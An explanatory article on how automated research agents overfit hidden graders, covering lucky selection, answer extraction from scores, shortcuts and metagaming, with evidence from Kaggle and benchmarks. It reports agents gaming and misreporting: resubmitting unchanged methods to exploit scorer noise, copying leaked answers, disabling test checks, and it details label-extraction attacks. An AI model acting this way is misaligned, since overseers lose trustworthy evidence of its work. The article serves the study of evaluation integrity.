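# How automated research agents overfit hidden graders, and which grader designs resist it

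## What is a hidden grader, and how can an agent overfit it?

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and revises experiments with little human direction. Its users give it a measurable goal, such as making a small language model answer medical questions more accurately, and a grader, which turns each submission into a score. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a benchmark, or a second language model that acts as judge. It is hidden if the agent cannot read its code, test items or answers. The agent often still has access to the benchmark's name and scoring formula, and in most set-ups it receives a score after every attempt.

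Those scores make overfitting possible. An agent that keeps trying things and checking its score can raise the score without getting better at what its users care about. People call this overfitting the grader, but they use the phrase loosely for several mechanisms that have little in common except that the score overstates how good the method is.

### The research loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a typical version of the loop, which they ran at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Their agents had to train known faults out of small language models, for instance sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. One round went roughly like this:

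1. The agent reads a briefing that names the fault, the benchmarks and the model's starting score on each. The briefing contains no test items.
2. It searches the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picks an idea, and writes a training program with a short paper explaining it.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and approves or rejects it.
4. The program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
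5. A separate evaluator loads the trained model, runs the benchmarks and sends back scores.
6. The agent notes the result and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score the training had closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% counted as 0.5. It returned these fractions, a pass or fail on general ability, and the geometric mean of the fractions, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agent therefore learned a fair amount each round, though it never saw the questions.

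Underneath the literature search and the paper-writing this is hill-climbing, which means changing a method repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, spelled it out in the instructions for their agents, which worked on small prediction tasks: edit one file, run the evaluator, keep the edit if the score improved, undo it if not, and never stop to ask a human. (Their test answers sat in a file that the agents could open but had orders not to use, so only a rule hid them.)

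### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three sets. They train versions of a model on the training data, compare them on the validation data, and pick one. They then use the test data to estimate how well the chosen version will do on cases they haven't tuned it for. That estimate is trustworthy only if nothing about the model depends on the test data.

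Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the mathematics. Let $R_D(f)$ be the true error rate of a method $f$ over the whole population of cases, and $R_S(f)$ its error rate on a test set $S$ of $n$ cases drawn at random from that population. If someone fixes $k$ methods before seeing any score, the chance that even one test score misses the truth by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

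With 150 methods and 10,000 test cases, the chance that any of the scores is off by more than two percentage points is at most about 10%. The formula behind this bound assumes that each method is independent of the test set $S$. An agent in a loop breaks that assumption, because its tenth method depends on the first nine scores, and those scores depend on which cases happened to land in $S$. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the classic reasoning for trusting a check on held-out data (data kept out of training for checking) fails as soon as a team changes its model in response to a score on that data.

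A test set that returns scores during development has therefore become a validation set, even if nobody has seen any of its items. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this was true of a test set that Anthropic's agents could query without limit. For the same reason, the competition host Kaggle uses a second, withheld set of answers for its final ranking.

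A dataset's role can change late in a project. Chen and colleagues never mentioned one benchmark to the agents, but they used it themselves to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they call it a validation set for that choice. Their test was an automated audit of the models' behaviour in conversation, which they did not use to select anything.

### Four routes to a misleading score

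Suppose the grader works as designed and its answers stay secret. There are still four ways for the score to mislead.

One way to overfit a hidden grader is to select lucky results. Hardt borrows an example from an XKCD cartoon: if you test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Likewise, if 150 submissions to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions were all pure guesswork, the average score would be close to 50%, but the best would probably be around 63%. Whoever made that submission would still score about 50% on new questions. Chen and colleagues note that their agents' best results have this upward bias, since each was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

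An agent can also extract answers from the scores. On an online quiz that shows only a total, a person can change one answer, resubmit, and see whether the total goes up or down. Repeating this on a true-or-false quiz of twenty questions reveals the whole key in at most 21 attempts, even if the person understands none of the questions. This works best when the agent submits a list of predictions, because it can then change each answer separately. An agent that must submit a trained model, as in the loop above, has a much harder time changing its answer to one unseen question without changing others.

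A third possibility is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the graded answer without the ability the grader was meant to measure. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that COVID-19 models had high accuracy on X-rays from sources they had trained on and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. This happens because a network can pick up on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned.

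Shortcuts are hard to detect because the pattern appears in both the development data and the test data. A new batch of X-rays from the same hospitals would contain the same clue, so the model would score well again. The score is a correct estimate of the model's performance at those hospitals, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of the model's ability to see pneumonia.

Finally, an agent can act on a guess about the grader's rules. It might guess that a scorer checks only a file's format, or that a model judge (a language model used as a grader) prefers confident summaries, and shape its submission to suit. Researchers call this metagaming, which means thinking about how one is graded, rewarded or overseen instead of about the task. If the guess is right, the score rises without the work improving, though a wrong guess wastes a submission. In one case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is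 Not an Oracle* (2026), the score rose after a revision that broke no rule and added nothing of substance but matched the phrasing a model judge preferred.

### Intent and rules

| Route | Does it need intent? | Does it break a rule? | Do fresh items from the same source expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting lucky results | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Extracting answers from scores | Usually | Often, at least in spirit | Yes |
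| Using a shortcut | Usually not | Rarely, unless the instructions forbid it | No |
| Acting on a guess about the rules | Usually | Often not | Not while the same grader marks them |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. Selection can happen without intent, but an agent can also do it deliberately. Chen and colleagues caught some of their agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scorer, and classed this as cheating. Someone who only blends their best-scoring submissions can partly extract the answers without meaning to, because each of those submissions scored well partly by agreeing with the hidden key. An agent that hill-climbs against a model judge may drift towards phrasing that the judge scores highly without ever guessing what that phrasing is.

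Whether a shortcut breaks a rule can depend on the prompt. Prasad and colleagues ran their tasks twice, once with a plain request for the best score and once with added warnings against leakage, duplicated records and similar traps. A solution that used such a shortcut broke the rules in the second condition but was arguably allowed in the first.

An agent's intent matters little for measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or whether the prompt explicitly prohibited the solution. That seems right for deciding whether to believe a score, but the agent's intent does matter for deciding how far to trust it with the next piece of work.

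### Overfitting, reward hacking and tampering

All four routes leave the grader hidden and intact. Reading a leaked answer key is a different failure, because the grader is then no longer hidden. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents had file tools and no sandbox. They listed a directory, found saved results from previous evaluations, read the expected answer for the current case and repeated it word for word. Altering the grader is also different, because the original grader no longer produces the score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found models that had disabled the checks inside a test so that their code would pass.

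Researchers in this area use terms inconsistently, and the same word often covers several of these things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applies "reward hacking" in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) both to exploiting bugs in scoring code and to subverting the set-up of a task. Prasad and colleagues extend it to ordinary optimisation that settles on a faulty measure without deliberate exploitation. Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into "solution contamination", where a model gets at the answers, and "grader gaming", which is where they put the disabled checks. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), where agents write benchmarks for other models, Li, Jin and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a benchmark that is hard only for the particular models the agent was optimising against.

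The older literature on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering more clearly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines reward gaming as exploiting a flaw in what the reward function rewards, and reward tampering as interfering with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends tampering to include influencing the feedback that people use to train the reward function.

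Three terms distinguish these cases. Adaptive overfitting occurs when a test loses accuracy because someone used earlier scores on it to choose later submissions. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that does not achieve what the score was for. Tampering means interfering with the grading machinery. The first two can occur together, as in answer extraction, or separately. Picking the luckiest of 150 honest attempts is adaptive overfitting, but few people would call it reward hacking. Exploiting a shortcut on the first submission is reward hacking in the broad sense, but it isn't adaptive overfitting because there were no earlier scores to adapt to.

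The remedies also differ. File permissions and separate machines protect against leaked keys and edited graders, but not against a lucky submission that an untouched grader scores correctly.

### Why safety research is exposed

In ordinary AI development, an inflated score usually comes to light soon, because the model disappoints its users or fails on the next benchmark and someone investigates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, lacks this correction. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful of its own accord, but they can't safely find out by deploying it and waiting. They instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results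 imply. If that judgement is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

Their argument applies even to an agent with no intent to sabotage. Suppose an agent is asked to reduce deception in a model and is graded by a hidden honesty test. It finds a training method that makes the model recognise the test's style of question and answer those questions truthfully. The score rises and the agent reports it accurately, but the model lies as often as before everywhere else. Bowkis and colleagues add that safety assessments combine many findings, and that findings from similar agents and methods tend to be wrong together. Five methods optimised against the same hidden benchmark share its quirks, so an assessor who counts them as five independent confirmations will be overconfident.

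Chen and colleagues argue that automation is comparatively safe for faults that already have public benchmarks, because tests fixed in advance decide whether a remedy works and the agent cannot succeed by persuading a human reviewer. This is an advantage, but it makes the result depend more heavily on the grader. If the agent has overfitted the benchmark, there is no human review to act as a second check, and someone still has to decide how much they can infer about deception in use from a score on a deception benchmark.

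## How much can scores alone reveal about hidden answers?

A score on a hidden test is an average over particular items, so it reveals a little about the answers to those items. How much an agent can gain from this depends on the number of items, the number of scores it sees and how it uses them. Even an agent that ignores this information can end up with a best score several points too high.

### The best of 150 scores

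Suppose an agent makes 150 submissions to a test of 1,000 items, and each submission would get 70% of all possible questions right. The scores won't all be 70%, because some submissions will happen to do better on these particular items. The typical size of this fluctuation is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}}\approx 0.0145$$

Suppose 150 submissions each have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores vary independently around it in a bell curve with a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 150 such scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the best submission will show roughly 74%, but its expected score on new questions is still 70%.

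More submissions inflate the best score only slowly. With 1,500 submissions, it would be about 75%. More items reduce the inflation considerably. With 10,000 items and 150 submissions, the best score would be about 71%.

The calculation assumes that the submissions are independent and equally good, but real submissions are neither. Variants of one program tend to get the same items right, so their scores rise and fall together and the luckiest score exceeds the others by less. Real submissions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true accuracies varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the noise, the top-scoring submission would score about 75% and have a true accuracy of nearly 73%. Picking the top scorer would then still be a sensible way to choose a method, but its score would be a poor estimate of how good the method is.

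### Changing one answer at a time

The quiz-taker in the previous section changed one answer at a time and watched the total. If a test has n yes-or-no items and the grader reports exact accuracy, each change raises or lowers the score by 1/n, so n + 1 submissions are enough to recover every answer. On a test of 1,000 items, each change moves the score by 0.1 percentage points, and 1,001 submissions are enough.

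Scores alone can reveal every answer on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions in about 750 submissions. The agent changes two answers at a time. Half the time, both changes are right or both are wrong, and the score shows which. Otherwise, one is right and one is wrong, so the score doesn't change and the agent needs one more submission to tell them apart. This averages 1.5 submissions per pair.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that recovering hidden answers from scores is an old puzzle, related to finding counterfeit coins on a spring scale and to the board game Mastermind. The best strategies need a number of submissions proportional to n/log n, where n is the number of answers. A key of 1,000 binary answers contains 1,000 bits, but each score can take only 1,001 values, so it reveals at most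 just under ten bits. No strategy can therefore guarantee the whole key in fewer than about 100 submissions.

Changing single answers also depends on an exact score. If the grader rounds to whole percentages, most single changes leave no trace.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that survives rounding and pays off long before the agent knows any answer for certain. In a slightly modified form it goes like this:

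1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below one half, so that a list with 48% becomes a list with 52%.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists in step 2. Reversing them makes use of every submission and simplifies the calculation.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The average distance of a bell curve from its centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, so after step 2 the lists are right slightly more than half the time, by an average margin of

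$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

With 1,000 items, $\delta$ is about 1.3 points. Now consider the k votes on one item. The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by $k\delta$, and the standard deviation of that number is about $\sqrt k/2$. The expected vote therefore lies $2\delta\sqrt k$ standard deviations on the right side of a tie. The height of the standard bell curve at its centre is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so as long as k is well below n, the chance that the majority is right exceeds one half by about

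$$\frac{2\delta\sqrt k}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For 150 submissions and 1,000 items, this comes to 0.123, so the final list scores about 62%. It scores 50% on fresh items because the votes on those items are still random.

The table compares this with other ways an agent with no ability at the task could use the same scores. The figures are expected values for an agent that makes 150 submissions on 1,000 yes-or-no items before submitting its final list.

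| What the agent does | Score on the hidden items | Score on fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best random list | 54% | 50% |
| Changes one answer at a time | 57% | 50% |
| Votes, discarding low-scoring lists | 59% | 50% |
| Votes, reversing low-scoring lists | 62% | 50% |
| Votes, weighting each list by its score | 65% | 50% |

The last row uses an improvement by Feldman and colleagues, who give more weight to lists whose scores are further from chance. With enough submissions, changing one answer at a time works best. After 1,001 submissions, it reveals the whole key, while the unweighted vote is still at about 79%.

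Blum and Hardt prove that $k$ submissions can inflate a score on $n$ hidden labels by order $\sqrt{k/n}$, even if each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or about three percentage points on 1,000 labels. They also simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The attack inflated the public score while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The attacker did not need to know which labels determined the public score.

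A research agent may well submit many ideas that turn out to be worthless, and combining the ones that scored best has much the same effect as doing so with random answers. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, showed this with brain-scan data from an Alzheimer's disease competition. They shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could truly predict them. They then fitted a separate model for each of 300 measurements, submitted every model to the leaderboard, and combined the highest-scoring measurements into a larger model. As they included more measurements, up to 30, the error on the leaderboard fell while the error on the final test rose. Each step was ordinary feature selection on trained models, so an agent could do the same in good faith.

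### How the metric changes the leak

Accuracy gives each item equal weight, which limits what one score can reveal. Log-loss, a common metric on Kaggle, leaks much more. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a submission gave to each correct answer. The submitter chooses these probabilities and so controls how much each item contributes to the score.

Suppose an attacker chooses predictions so that a "yes" in the key adds one unit of loss on the first item, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The total, written in binary, then gives the key. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single score can reveal every label, for any number of classes, if the arithmetic is precise enough. With this doubling scheme, 1,000 items would need a number about 300 digits long, so on an ordinary scorer an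 attacker must work through the test in batches. Aggarwal and colleagues also give attacks that tolerate limited precision and noisy scores. In the experiments in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), the number of labels an attacker could recover perfectly fell as the noise grew.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried the batch method on the first stage of a real contest. Entrants had to sort 512 cervical scans into three classes, and could submit guesses up to five times a day to see their log-loss on all 512. He probed mostly four and then six scans at a time, choosing the probabilities so that each possible combination of labels gave a distinguishable score. After 98 submissions he had every label, a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. Changing one answer at a time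 against an exact accuracy score would have taken 513 submissions. The final ranking used a larger test set. He had only uniform guesses for the other three-quarters of its scans, and he dropped to 225th.

Another common metric, AUC, is the chance that a submission ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so the submitter cannot give each item its own weight, but the score can still reveal labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four items and predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the labels must be positive, negative, positive, negative, because no other set of labels produces that score. A perfect score of 1 would reveal less, because three different sets of labels fit it.

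In a larger example, a contestant who has an AUC of 0.985 on 100 items and knows that 45 are negative and 55 positive can conclude that the 7 lowest-ranked items are negative and the 17 highest-ranked are positive. But this requires an already excellent classifier and knowledge of the class counts. Whitehill also proves that the number of answer keys consistent with any given AUC strictly between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the number of items, so searching them all is feasible only for tiny tests.

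Feldman and colleagues show that when an attacker knows nothing about the answers, the number of submissions needed for a given gain in accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so its score reveals little about any one item.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The majority vote's true accuracy is 50%, but its 62% score on 1,000 items gives a textbook 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 65%, which wrongly suggests some ability. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the guarantee behind such an interval holds only if the analyst chose the procedure without looking at the data.

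Correcting for the number of submissions is not enough. For 151 submissions and a 5% chance of error, the previous section's bound for k fixed methods gives a margin of 6.6 points, which still excludes 50%.

This correction fails because it counts only the lists that the agent submitted. The first 150 were random and did not depend on the key, but the final vote depended on which of them the agent had reversed. Different test items would have led to different reversals and a different vote. There are up to $2^{150}$ combinations of reversals, and a safe margin has to cover the final lists from all of them. With that number, the same bound gives a margin of about 23 points, which is wide enough to include 50%. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths, in which an analyst runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data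 had been different.

For methods fixed in advance, the possible error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so it stays limited even after thousands of submissions. When each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

### Limits that no scorer can escape

All of this assumes a grader that reports the plain average, perhaps rounded. A grader might instead add noise or withhold some scores, and a branch of theory called adaptive data analysis studies how much that can help. In its standard model, a scorer holds n random items from some population. An analyst asks a series of questions about the population, such as what share of all possible cases a given model gets right, and may base each question on earlier answers. The scorer has to keep every answer close to the true value for the population, using only its n items.

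If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, plain averages over a sample of n data points remain accurate for a number of questions nearly exponential in n. They can fail much sooner if the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) notes that a number of questions proportional to n is enough to reconstruct nearly all the data, after which one more question can exploit whatever is unusual about the sample. The paper also shows that a practical scorer can stay accurate for about n² questions by adding random noise to each answer.

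*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no scorer that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², so in the worst case adding noise is already close to the best that such a scorer can do.

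Both proofs construct an analyst who defeats every such scorer. The analyst knows the whole population and tries to find out which n items the scorer holds, using a technique from the film industry. A distributor can give each subscriber a copy with its own pattern of tiny marks, then trace a pirated copy to someone who leaked it, even if several subscribers mixed their copies together. In the proofs, the questions serve as the marks, and accurate answers reveal items that the scorer used to compute them. Encryption hides what each question means for items outside the sample, so the scorer can answer only from the items it holds. The analyst excludes each identified item from later questions. Once nearly the whole sample is known, the scorer has almost no secret data left to use, and the analyst can ask a question that it will get badly wrong.

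Hardt and Ullman's method needs roughly n² questions for each of the n items, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman use a more efficient tracing scheme that recovers the whole sample with about n² questions in total.

These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography assumes this too. The theorems also assume that the items are complex enough for the number of possible items to far exceed the sample, since the averages of a sample that covered almost everything would be right. When the number of features per item is itself around n², Steinke and Ullman need no cryptographic assumption, and even a scorer with unlimited computing power fails. The theorems apply to a scorer that has to estimate the answer to each question, though Steinke and Ullman's results hold even if it is accurate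 on only somewhat more than half of the questions. Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard avoids the hardness result because it guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best result so far.

### Worst cases and ordinary agents

For a test of 1,000 items, n² is a million, far more than the 150 or so submissions in a typical agent run. The theorems leave out constant factors, so a million isn't a safe submission budget. The hardness results rule out a grader that can answer unlimited questions with guaranteed accuracy, but they are little help in estimating how much a particular agent has overfitted after a weekend of work.

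The guarantees also have to hold for analysts who try to mislead the scorer, and most analysts don't. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that the proven guarantees for noise-adding scorers were often worse than what one gets by splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each question. Loose mathematical bounds explain only part of this. When the paper simulated a hostile analyst against a scorer with 5,000 data points, the actual error came within a factor of 2.5 of its improved bound, even at 50,000 questions, so the bound is reasonably tight for that kind of analyst.

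Feldman and colleagues tested how much a deliberate attack could raise a score on a realistic benchmark. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, and gave the attacker the outputs of a model that was already about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy considered only the two classes the model ranked highest for each image, which made each label a binary choice. With 5,000 submissions, it raised the score by only about 3 percentage points. They doubt that a well-meaning researcher would stumble on such an attack.

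Smaller tests with fewer possible answers are more vulnerable to these attacks. Suppose an agent has a good model for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items but is unsure about 200 of them, on which it does no better than guessing. If it applies the boosting attack to only those 200, 150 submissions would raise its overall score by about 5 points, which could easily be mistaken for a real improvement to the method.

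### Shortcuts need no leak

Every result above measures overfitting as the gap between a score and the true average score across the population the test items came from. A shortcut, such as recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, does not create this gap. A model can learn the shortcut from its training data and score highly on its first submission, before the agent receives any feedback.

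Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the criticism that researchers end up building models that exploit artifacts in the data, so test scores give a skewed picture of what the models can do. Adding test items or allowing fewer submissions would not correct this. A grader that had a million X-rays and allowed only one submission would give the model the same high score, with a smaller margin of error.

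## Did people overfit hidden test sets in Kaggle competitions and on public benchmarks?

People mostly did not overfit them. Contestants and researchers have sent thousands of submissions to the same hidden tests, enough in principle for some of the attacks in the previous section, yet their scores have usually held up on data they could not adapt to. Most of the exceptions involve very small tests, or hidden data that differed from the data used to compute the visible scores. AI agents work under different conditions, so the same may not be true of them.

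### How Kaggle's two leaderboards work

Kaggle has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how they usually work. The test set has a public part and a private part, which Kaggle shuffles together and releases without answers. Entrants submit predictions for every item and should not know which part an item belongs to. The server scores both parts but shows only the public score. When the competition ends, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winners.

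Kaggle ranks a team by the best private score among the entries it selected. Kooklan (2026) explains this rule in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, an account of a competition in which he selected two entries. Teams choose their entries without seeing any private scores, and a team that chooses those with the highest public scores is selecting partly for luck.

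Many teams move up or down when the private leaderboard opens, which Kaggle users call a shake-up. A large shake-up doesn't prove overfitting. If a hundred teams have public scores within one percentage point of each other, and chance moves each private score by about a point, the private ranking will be very different from the public one even if nobody adapted to the public items. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores rather than ranks.

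### The 2019 meta-analysis

Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants got no feedback from the private part of the test set, so the gap between a submission's public and private scores estimates how far it had adapted to the public part. They analyzed the 34 competitions scored by accuracy in the most detail.

The researchers first plotted private against public accuracy for all submissions. If overfitting had been widespread, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two scores rose together and stayed nearly equal.

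They then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where adaptation should be strongest. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the deviations were no more than about one percentage point. One of these, a speech-recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items. If the answers had been yes or no, one entrant who saw all the scores could have recovered the public answer key several times over. Yet the leading submissions tended to do slightly better on the private part.

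Finally, Roelofs and colleagues compared the results with chance. For each submission, they took the total number of errors and calculated how unevenly a random split would divide them. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than this calculation predicted, particularly among the top submissions. They were least common among teams' first submissions. This suggests some adaptation took place. But on a test with hundreds of thousands of items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, and the calculation assumed a separate random split for each submission, when all submissions shared one.

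Five of the 34 competitions had average gaps of more than about two points:

- In one, the organisers had divided the items in a way that made the public and private parts systematically different.
- Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the items were far from independent.
- The other three had tiny tests: a public part of 90 items in one case, and private parts of 100 and 209 in the others.

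Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. That may be too generous, because although noisy scores from small tests could explain some of the gap, small tests are also the easiest to overfit. The paper tentatively suggests a minimum of 10,000 test items, and many graders for research agents use far fewer.

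The other 86 competitions looked similar, including 29 that used a form of log-loss, which can leak much more information than accuracy. The researchers could not calculate error bars for these from the available data, so they could not separate small amounts of overfitting from noise.

### New test sets for ImageNet

Public benchmarks often have no private leaderboard, so checking them for overfitting means collecting new data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the ImageNet models' rankings on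 old and new data as remarkably consistent.

Overfitting does not easily explain the fall in accuracy, because the models' rankings held on the new images. If researchers had been fitting quirks of the old test, the highest-scoring models should have benefited most from those quirks, and the rankings should have changed. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that Recht and colleagues had evidence for a different cause, systematic effects of how they had assembled the new tests. A newly collected test cannot cleanly separate these two explanations, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, whereas a random split like Kaggle's can.

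### Why similar models overfit less

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer one reason why heavy test set reuse did so little damage. As Bertran and colleagues summarize the argument, the models people submit often make very similar predictions, which allows tighter guarantees against overfitting.

A simple calculation shows why. Only items on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference between their scores. If two equally good models differ in this way on a fraction $d$ of all cases, the difference between their scores on $n$ test items has a standard deviation of

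$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 75% and the test has 10,000 items. If their errors are independent, $d$ is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points. If they are close variants and $d$ is 0.05, the standard deviation is only about 0.2 points. Picking the best of many close variants therefore gains much less from luck than picking the best of many unrelated models. Combining similar models by majority vote also achieves little, since their predictions mostly agree.

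This explanation fits ImageNet well, since most of the models that Recht and colleagues tested were convolutional neural networks. It may not be enough for Kaggle, where entrants used a broad range of methods, although many relied on the same software libraries.

### The record since 2019

In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) reviewed 15 years of competitions and found that public and private scores differed on average by about 5–10% of the range of public scores. This is a rough measure of overfitting because it counts gaps in both directions, so it includes chance and differences between the two datasets. A single terrible submission can also widen the range and make every gap look smaller.

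Their exceptions are more informative. In a contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores approached perfection, while private scores, which depended on real stock prices after the deadline, barely improved. In the M5 competition to forecast daily sales at Walmart, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05 because this raised their public scores and sales had always risen in June. When that pattern broke in June 2016, some of the top 100 teams fell far in the rankings, and teams that had relied on their own validation data rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. More data from the public period would not have exposed the mistake, because the multipliers worked in that period. In a brain-tumour contest with only about 310 samples, even the better scores were hard to tell from guesswork.

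Kooklan shows in much more detail how one person overfits. His competition asked for three muscle measurements from ultrasound images, with 103 public and 206 private images. The score was an average error, so he could isolate the effect of a single change by comparing two submissions. He did this for 65 changes and checked whether each moved the score in the same direction on the private images as on the public ones.

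| Kind of change | Number of changes | Same direction on private images |
|---|---|---|
| To his own measurement program | 24 | 17 |
| To how he blended it with other entrants' programs | 21 | 19 |
| Small corrections late in the competition | 20 | 9 |

The late corrections, such as adding 3% to the lengths measured on certain scanners, did no better than chance. Changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01 moved the private score in the same direction in 23 of 29 cases, compared with 12 of 21 for changes that moved the public score by less than 0.003.

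Kooklan's main entry included the best of about 20 late corrections. Together they cut his public error from 0.2484 to 0.2392 but barely changed his private error, raising it by 0.0003, so his public score was misleading. He had also built a simpler version to guard against overfitting, but he tuned it on the same public scores, and it did worse than his main entry on the private images. All this was within the rules, since the organiser allowed one setting per type of scanner and prohibited only the tuning of individual test images. He finished 69th of 690 teams.

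Small private tests can also wrongly suggest overfitting. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) analysed a search engine leaderboard with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The top entry on the public queries ranked between third and sixth on the private ones, depending on the metric and the relevance labels. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because 45 queries give noisy rankings and the institution behind the entry had submitted only twice. The organisers allowed each group two submissions a month and made every submission public, so that repeated small variations would be visible. They still worried that groups could overfit collectively by sharing ideas that had scored well on the same queries.

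### What the ARC Prize changed

The ARC Prize is a competition for systems that solve visual puzzles, each with its own rule. Its organisers were uneasy about their private test set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the set had contained the same 100 tasks since 2019, and that four competitions had used it for their running leaderboards, giving entrants roughly 10,000 scores.

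The organisers described this as a risk of overfitting and did not show that it had happened. Extracting answers would have been difficult, because each answer is a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible values per cell, so a guess is almost never right. Selecting programs that scored well by luck is a more plausible problem. For a system that can solve about half of such tasks, the standard error on 100 tasks is five percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap between the best scores in 2024 (55.5% and 53.5%).

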